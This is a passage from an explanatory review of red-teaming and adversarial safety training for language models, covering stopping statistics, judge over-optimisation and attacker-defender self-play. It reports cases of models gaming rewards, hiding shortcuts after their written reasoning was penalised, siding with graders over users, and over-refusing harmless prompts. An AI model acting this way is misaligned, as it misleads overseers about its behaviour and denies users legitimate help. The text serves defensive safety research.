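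Other differences may help the defender. KataGo learned only from games, while a language model's training data includes a lot of text about deception, which might help it recognise a new variant of a familiar trick, as amateur Go players do. The Go attackers could also query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit queries, block accounts and update the model during an attack, but it loses these protections if it releases the weights.

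Robust overfitting may be a smaller problem for language models, because a language-model loop can generate new attacks in every round, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same images up to 200 times. The risk is greater if the loop reuses a short list of harmful requests. Holding out some requests and tracking the results on them, as Rice and colleagues did with images, would reveal the problem with little extra work.

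A Go program also cannot fool the judge or refuse every request, two things that can make a language-model loop look finished.

*GPT-Red* supports Yang and colleagues' finding that a changing attacker trains a better defender than a fixed one. On held-out prompt-injection tests, the defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up most robust, and their scores rose fairly steadily during training. This is a reason to keep training the attacker, but it does not show when to stop. In Go, each new defender beat all earlier attackers, and researchers found the remaining weakness only when they trained another attacker against the final version.

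## How many failed attacks are enough: statistical stopping rules

If an attacker fails in all 1,000 attempts, its measured success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on the true rate, so a team can choose the bound it needs and test until the results support it. Most of these methods assume random samples, but an attacker that learns from its failures does not sample at random.

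### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of another. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

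*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 failed attempts, the upper bound is 0.3%. A team that wants a bound of 0.05% needs about 6,000 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if two succeed, it becomes 6.3.

Even a very low attack success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At 0.05%, the figure in one of OpenAI's GPT-Red results, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. In 10,000 attempts it is over 99%.

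Real attempts are often not independent. In Tava's experiment, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. If all 1,536 attacks had failed, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.2%. But attacks that pursue the same request may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the team would have had only 96 independent results, and the bound would have been 3.1%. Near-copies of a single attack cause the same problem.

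An average rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a rate of 0.05% could mean that every prompt works once in 2,000 tries on average. It could also mean that one prompt in 2,000 works every time and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 39% chance of success either way. But if a few prompts always work, anyone who finds one can reuse it and publish it.

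### Checking the results repeatedly

The rule of three assumes that the team runs one test and fixes its size in advance. Suppose a team instead runs 300 new attempts after each training round and stops if they all fail, aiming for an attack success rate below 1%. A defender with a rate of exactly 1% passes one such test 5% of the time. If training doesn't improve the defender, its chance of passing at least one of ten tests is 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

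Repeated looks at one growing set of results overlap, so errors build up more slowly than they would across separate sets. If a team runs a standard 5% test after each tenth of the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more looks. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop.

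Sequential tests solve this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the modern versions as betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that attacks succeed at least 1% of the time. The bettor starts with $1, and after each attempt the balance is multiplied by

1 + λ(0.01 − *x*)

where *x* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bets. If the true rate is 1% or more, the balance does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $20 to one in 20. The team can therefore check after every attempt and stop as soon as the balance reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of passing a defender that should have failed.

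The table compares the number of attempts needed to show that the rate is below 1%.

| Successful attacks | Test of a size fixed in advance | Betting with λ = 1 | Betting with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 302 | 601 |
| 1 | 473 | 765 | 739 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,229 | 877 |

If no attack succeeds, being able to stop at any time requires only three extra attempts. Large bets lose almost everything when an attack succeeds, so smaller bets are better if the team expects a few successes. The team can also split its dollar among several bet sizes.

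A team has to reset the balance to $1 whenever training changes the defender, because evidence about an old version does not carry over. If it tests ten versions, it still has ten chances to pass a bad one. To keep the total risk at 5%, it could require a balance of $200 for each version, which takes 533 failed attempts in a row when λ is 1.

Human testers and learning attackers choose each attack based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that this invalidates classical statistical tests, which need a sampling plan fixed in advance, and proposes betting methods that allow any way of choosing the next test. The mathematics still works, but a high balance is evidence only that some of the attempts made had less than a 1% chance of success. For example, a tester who repeated one useless attack 302 times would reach a balance of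 $20.

### The chance of finding a new kind of failure

Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so the kinds of failure they have not seen may matter more than the overall failure rate. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' methods to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs.

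The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of attempts

It works because an attempt's result is new compared with all the others only if no other attempt produced that kind of result. Counting the kinds seen exactly once therefore shows how often an attempt finds something the rest of the sample missed.

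In an invented example, a team makes 2,000 attacks on a frozen defender and 100 succeed:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 48 |
| Translation | 27 |
| False claim of authority | 15 |
| Encoded text | 6 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

The attack success rate is 5%, but the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is 4/2,000, or 0.2%, because four kinds appeared exactly once in 2,000 attempts. Another 2,000 attempts should find about four new kinds at most, since the chance falls as the team discovers more. The estimate depends on how the team sorts its failures. If it filed those four kinds together under "other", no kind would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

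*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that even when a fuzzing campaign has exposed no errors, the method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. The tester counts kinds of program behaviour instead of kinds of error. The bound holds because an input that triggers the first error also produces a new kind of behaviour. If the attempts are independent, however, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound whenever more than three behaviours have appeared exactly once.

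The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution. AFL, the fuzzer that Böhme tested, breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new behaviour and alters them to make new ones. Böhme ran it on six programs for 8.2 months of computing time and found that the estimates still became more accurate as the runs went on. That is encouraging, but a learning attacker may change its behaviour much more than AFL does.

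Suppose such an attacker finds ten kinds of failure in its first 1,000 attempts, each once, so the estimate is 1%. It spends the next 1,000 attempts on variations of those ten successes and finds no new kinds. Every kind has now appeared many times, so the estimate falls to zero, but only because the attacker stopped exploring. Tava's attackers narrowed their range in this way as they improved. The estimate can also be too low just before a breakthrough, because a new success gives the attacker a starting point for finding related failures it would hardly ever have found before.

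*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with betting. A bettor wagers that the next session with an AI system will not reveal a new kind of failure. New kinds are common at first and would wipe out most of the balance, so the method divides the starting money among bettors who begin at different times. It converts their total balance into an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the team can stop when the bound falls below its target.

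Li and colleagues tested the method by drawing at random from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the true chance stayed below the bound throughout the first 3,000 sessions, against a target of 95%. But the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new kind of failure. When an automatic judge did most of the labelling, one version of the method needed only 896 verified labels, but 8,943 sessions.

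Their method also lets testers try some tasks more often than real users would, by weighting the results to compensate. The testers must know how much more or less likely each task is in testing than in real use, and there must be a limit on how far a task can be under-represented. They can calculate this ratio if they draw tasks from a list with probabilities they have chosen. They can't calculate it for an attacker that invents new prompts as it learns, because nobody knows how likely a real attacker is to write the same prompts. The method also assumes that known failures stay known, so the bound would no longer hold if a later round of training undid an earlier fix.

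### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A count of successful attacks ignores near misses. A model may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They use it to predict failures among far more prompts than they test:

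1. Collect a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, either by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on) and fit a straight line.
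5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line. In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, with every tenfold increase in prompts:

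| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

With one answer per prompt, the 1,000 test prompts would probably produce no harmful answers, so the team would not see the trend.

The main experiments concerned instructions for making or using 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to stop.

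Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each prompt is tried once. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average factor of 14 for 10,000 prompts and 23 for 500,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by factors of about 200 and 500. The largest simulated deployments reused prompts from a pool of 100,000, so they are a weaker test of extrapolation than their size suggests.

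Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, 75% of forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method is useful in a safety-training loop mainly because elicitation probabilities can keep falling after the measured attack success rate has reached zero, so a team could use them to tell whether another round is still helping. It is less reliable for forecasting real attacks, because Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt and that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones.

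### Reusing a held-out test

A held-out test gives an unbiased score the first time a team uses it. If the team tests many versions and keeps the best, as in population-based training, the winning score is inflated. The inflation can be much worse if the team also uses each result to design the next version.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% and the combined one about 61%. Both would score 50% on new data.

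Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps entrants from building on small lucky gains. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas with ordinary scores it can grow with the square root. A version that sets the margin automatically requires a gain of about one standard error. It showed only a small bias under the attack, and it barely changed the rankings when they reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions. However, the Ladder hides regression, because a safety team whose new defender is worse than the last sees the same score as if nothing had changed.

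*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes the reusable holdout, which is better suited to detecting overfitting. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst does not overfit too often. This guarantee requires both sets to be random samples from the same source. A safety team that deliberately holds out different kinds of attack could copy the procedure but would lose the guarantee.

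Reusing a test set may do little harm in ordinary machine learning. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, then compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with much less data. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and task, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The top-ranked model never changed, as long as every model had the same advantage.

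That result is only partly reassuring for adversarial testing. Fregonara and colleagues chose their settings at random and call random search "a weak adaptive querier", whereas a safety-training loop uses the results of one round to plan the next. Stable rankings also help less when the decision depends on an absolute threshold. A gain of one percentage point hardly matters at 80% accuracy, but it could make a 2% attack success rate look like 1%.

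Safety teams also tend to track several scores, such as refusal rate and results by language and type of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that revealing several scores makes a test much easier to overfit. They built submissions that sent each question to one of two language models at random, then used the feedback to combine the promising ones. When the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score, between 1% and 76% of trials, depending on the benchmark, produced a final submission that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When it also revealed task-by-task scores for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the range was 88% to 100%.

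These were deliberate attacks with at least 2,048 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. A team that checks a held-out score once per round for ten rounds has far fewer chances to overfit. It can avoid the problem entirely by leaving one set of attacks unused until the final decision. The larger danger is that a real attacker will use an attack outside the set. Reuse inflated scores by at most a few points in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, whereas changing the attack broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

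### The attacker that was sampled

All these statistical rules apply only to the attacker or source of prompts that produced the sample. For example, when the patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the early-passing attacker, the rule of three put that attacker's true win rate below 0.3%. Later results don't contradict that bound, but it did not apply to the cyclic attacker, which beat the same program in almost every game.

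The rules also treat all failures alike. An upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate may be acceptable for mild rudeness but is far too high for help with a biological weapon. Li and colleagues note that if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

A team can partly address the problem of untested attackers by counting attackers instead of attempts. Suppose it trains ten new attackers independently against the frozen defender, and none reaches a 20% success rate. The team has ten results, however many prompts each attacker tried, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next attacker will reach 20% is 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 attackers that all stay below 20%, and the bound would still apply only to attackers trained by the same method from similar starting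 points.

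## When training satisfies the judge instead of the goal, 2022 to 2026

A statistical bound on the attack success rate assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If a model learns to give harmful answers that the judge marks as safe, the measured rate falls but the model gets no safer. A larger sample does not correct this, because the error is in the scoring.

The same problem can arise whenever developers train a model to earn a high score. They usually want something that is hard to measure, such as answers that people would find helpful and harmless, so they train on a substitute that is easier to measure, called a proxy. The proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training rewards the model for better answers, but also for exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Past some point, the proxy score can keep rising while the answers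 get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The gold and proxy experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them gold scores. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

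They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) over answers *y* from the optimised model

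Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after optimisation. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. For best-of-n it is approximately ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of its square root, *d*. If *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, then

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

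The constant α describes how fast real gains grow, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. Both come from fitting the curves to data, and their values differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

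### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where *R* = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where *R* = β*d*.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, and that the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of *d*. The peak is then at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers.

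| Answers per prompt | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Between 100 and 60,000 answers, the proxy score rises by two-thirds and the gold score ends slightly lower. The proxy column doesn't show where the gold score peaks. A team could calculate that point only if it knew α and β, and estimating them requires gold scores.

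Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers would still improve the true score, though by less than the proxy indicated. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

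Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. The size of the language model mattered less, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a penalty for KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

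They also calculated what should happen if a team collects new labels and trains a new proxy at regular intervals. If *k* proxies each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, adding up the *k* shorter curves gives

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

The peak moves *k* times further out if every new proxy is as good as the first and the distances add up. This can hold only up to some value of *k*. Still, it suggests that a safety-training loop benefits from updating its judge as well as its attacker, because ten rounds against an unchanged judge amount to one long optimisation run.

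### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that answers also improve and then get worse under direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the gold score. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

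Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data reduced over-optimisation, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Beyond a certain point, raising *K* without collecting more data brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. *K* should grow with log *M*, so with ten times as many comparisons the limit should rise by only about 2.3.

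Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, *M*, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, log *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* itself explained 57.1%. Returns therefore diminish sharply, but the results for this proxy barely distinguish the first two formulas. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

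### Stopping early against a flawed reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that relies on a limit to how wrong the proxy can be and needs no gold scores during training.

The rule represents a model's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward function gives every entry a value, so the reward rises fastest when the list changes in a particular direction. θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction.

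Now suppose that a training step changes behaviour in a direction at an angle φ from the proxy's. The proxy reward then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The step is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, so it cannot reduce the true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. Beyond that, it might. The team should therefore stop when

gain in proxy reward / size of the change in behaviour < sin θ × maximum rate

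If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the proxy reward's rate of increase falls to 17% of its maximum, but if θ is 30 degrees, training has to stop when that rate falls to 50%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle could start to fall.

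The guarantee depends on θ being an upper limit on the real angle. If θ is too low, the rule may give no protection, and if it is higher than the real angle, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by comparing the proxy with an expensive but reliable measure, such as expert judgement. In a safety-training loop, an estimate based on ordinary answers could be much too low, because attackers look for unusual answers that the judge gets wrong.

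A team could apply the rule only approximately, because nobody can list everything a language model might do. But the reasoning behind it helps interpret a plateau. When the judge's score rises only slowly while the model's behaviour is still changing a lot, most of that change isn't improving the score, and further training is riskier than it looks.

### An attacker that stopped asking for harm

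Attackers can exploit a judge too. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, which trains an attacker and a defender in turn. A model called Qwen3Guard judged the response to each attack, and the attacker earned 1 point if the response was unsafe, 0.5 if controversial and 0 if safe.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on this reward alone, its reward kept rising, but its prompts gradually lost the intent of the harmful requests. One original request was for a social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting the response. They concluded that the attacker had overfitted to the judge, which gave high scores even to prompts that did not reliably produce harmful responses.

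A team going by the in-loop score would think its attacker was getting stronger. But the defender would be training on prompts that asked for nothing harmful, and might learn to refuse prompts with strange formatting.

To prevent this, EvoSafety rewards the attacker only if its prompt is close enough in meaning to the original request. Other systems compare the request with the response, which requires running the model under attack first. But both comparisons are still proxies, so an attacker might satisfy them by repeating words from the request. A strict threshold could also rule out real attacks that disguise their purpose.

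### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

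Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

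A team that counted mentions of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Written reasoning is therefore more useful as a check if training never rewards or penalises it. Even then the check is incomplete, because the model's reasoning already left out about one shortcut in nine at the start.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might also learn the more general strategy of predicting what the judge rewards and doing that. It could then score well with any judge whose criteria it could predict, regardless of what its developers wanted.

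Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained each version on synthetic documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

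The two beliefs need to conflict. If the documents stated only that the grader preferred a certain style of code, a model that adopted the style might be seeking reward, or it might have assumed that users wanted the same style. Stating that users prefer the opposite style makes it possible to tell these explanations apart.

A safety team could run this test on saved versions of its defender. If later versions increasingly sided with the grader, a good score from the judge would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The team would need to train a copy of each version further, changing the intended beliefs without changing much else. The o3 result comes from a single run, so it does not show that safety-training loops have the same effect.

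### Using a second judge

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to score the defender with a second judge that training has never used. This works to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

Suppose that an answer's true safety is *X*, and that the judges' scores are *X* + *E*₁ and *X* + *E*₂, where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are their errors. All three are normally distributed with equal variance, and the errors are unrelated to *X*. If a team selects answers that the first judge scores 2 points above the mean, their true safety is on average only 1 point above the mean, because half of the apparent gain is error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second judge scores those answers on average 1 + ρ points above the mean.

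| Correlation between the judges' errors | First judge | Second judge | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second judge reveals only a fifth of the inflation. Gao and colleagues warn that real reward models may be substantially correlated. A second judge from a different developer, with different training data and instructions, is likely to be more independent, but two language models may still make some of the same errors.

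The second judge also has to be accurate. Gao and colleagues' gold scores were correct by definition, whereas the automatic judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were little better than chance. Like any held-out test, a second judge loses its value as a check if the team keeps using it to choose between defenders.

### Tracking the gap between judges

A difference between two judges in a single round is hard to interpret. It may reflect overfitting, but one judge may also be stricter, or the two may disagree about certain kinds of answer. EvoSafety's attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time according to Qwen3Guard, the judge used to train the attacker, and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1, a gap of 6.5 points. Overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't explain the larger gap for ActorAttack, an existing method that did not train against it in this experiment (75.4% and 40.9%).

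Changes in the gap are more informative. In this invented example, both judges score the same 1,000 attacks in each round:

| Round | Attack success, training judge | Attack success, second judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | 11 points |
| 4 | 4% | 22% | 18 points |

In round 4, the training judge's figure more than halves, while the second judge's stays about the same (a 2-point difference could easily be chance). The defender may have started to exploit the training judge. The team should pause training and check whether this has happened.

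Gaps in percentage points normally shrink as both rates approach zero, so even a constant gap can be a warning. A widening gap does not show which judge is wrong, because the defender may have moved to a style of answer that the second judge wrongly flags as harmful. If both judges make the same mistake, the gap stays small however bad the answers become.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Human reviewers can settle the disagreements. Suppose in round 4, the second judge flags all 40 answers that the training judge flagged, plus 180 that it passed. The team confirms that the 40 are harmful and reads the 180. If 150 of those are harmful too, the true attack success rate is at least 19%, and the training judge's 4% is far too low. If only 30 are harmful, the rate is at least 7%, and much of the gap comes from the second judge's false alarms.

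The team also needs people to read a random sample of the 780 answers that both judges passed, because no other part of the audit can reveal a mistake the judges share. If they read 300 and find no harm, the rule of three puts the harmful share of the 780 below about 1%, or eight answers. The auditors should not know which round an answer came from or what the judges decided, because either could influence them.

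They should read the attacks as well as the answers. Anyone who had read EvoSafety's formatting rules would have noticed that the request for a social security number was missing.

Human audits are slow, and an audit of a few hundred answers will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. People also make mistakes that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, only appeared to grasp a ball. A reader without the relevant expertise can mistake a dangerous chemistry answer for a harmless one, or a useless answer for a dangerous one.

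## Language models that attack and defend in training, 2023 to 2026

Many safety-training loops use a second language model as the attacker, or make one model play both roles. Early systems trained the two sides in separate rounds, while some later ones update both every few steps. Frequent updates give the attacker less time to specialise in beating an outdated defender. They also remove the pause between rounds when a team could test a frozen defender, so the decision to stop depends more on training curves.

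### From separate rounds to continuous training

MART, which Suyu Ge and colleagues released in 2023, alternated between attacking a defender model and fine-tuning it on safe answers. After four rounds, the defender produced up to 84.7% fewer unsafe answers on benchmarks of adversarial prompts. SEAS, a 2024 system, improved an attacker and a defender over three rounds.

Self-RedTeam, which appeared in 2025, did away with rounds. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to attack and defend. Each training step has four parts:

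1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. Harmful requests become disguised attacks, and harmless ones become prompts that only look like attacks.
2. The same model, under different instructions, answers the rewritten prompt. Neither role sees the other's private reasoning.
3. A judge decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
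4. The two roles receive opposite rewards for the outcome, and both rewards change the model's weights in a single update.

Training ran for 300 steps, during which a preset schedule cut the learning rate by 90%. This tends to flatten the curves even when there is more to learn, so a plateau late in such a run is weak evidence that either side has finished improving.

Two other systems use separate models for attack and defense. AdvGame, from the 2025 paper *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, updates both models during play using comparisons between better and worse outputs. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between them, freezing the attacker while the defender learns and then updating the attacker.

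Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how the frequency of switching between attacker and defender affects their method, AdvGRPO, which normally switches every ten steps. When they switched after every step, average attack success against the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 22.9% on one held-out benchmark and from 22.9% to 28.2% on another. Runs with different random seeds typically varied by five or six points, so neither difference is clearly real.

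AdvGRPO has an explicit rule for choosing the final version, which is to keep the defender from the point where the attack reward first levels off. Bullwinkel and colleagues reasoned that neither side improved after that, and that more training would only risk overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. The rule may limit overfitting, but it does not distinguish a robust defender from a stuck attacker, because the reward levels off in both cases. The timing is also ambiguous, because the rewards settled after about 500 steps, the maximum length of the run, and the learning rate was falling on a preset schedule here too.

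### What the held-out tests contain

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared defenders trained from Qwen2.5-7B with three of these methods. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper. The first four columns give attack success rates on held-out benchmarks, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
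|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame was the safest or tied for safest on every benchmark, but it refused almost a fifth of the harmless prompts. In AdvGRPO, training against the larger attacker produced the safer defender.

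These benchmarks consist of stored prompts, which cannot adapt to the defender. For example, Liu and colleagues used adversarial HarmBench prompts that came from attacks on 22 other models.

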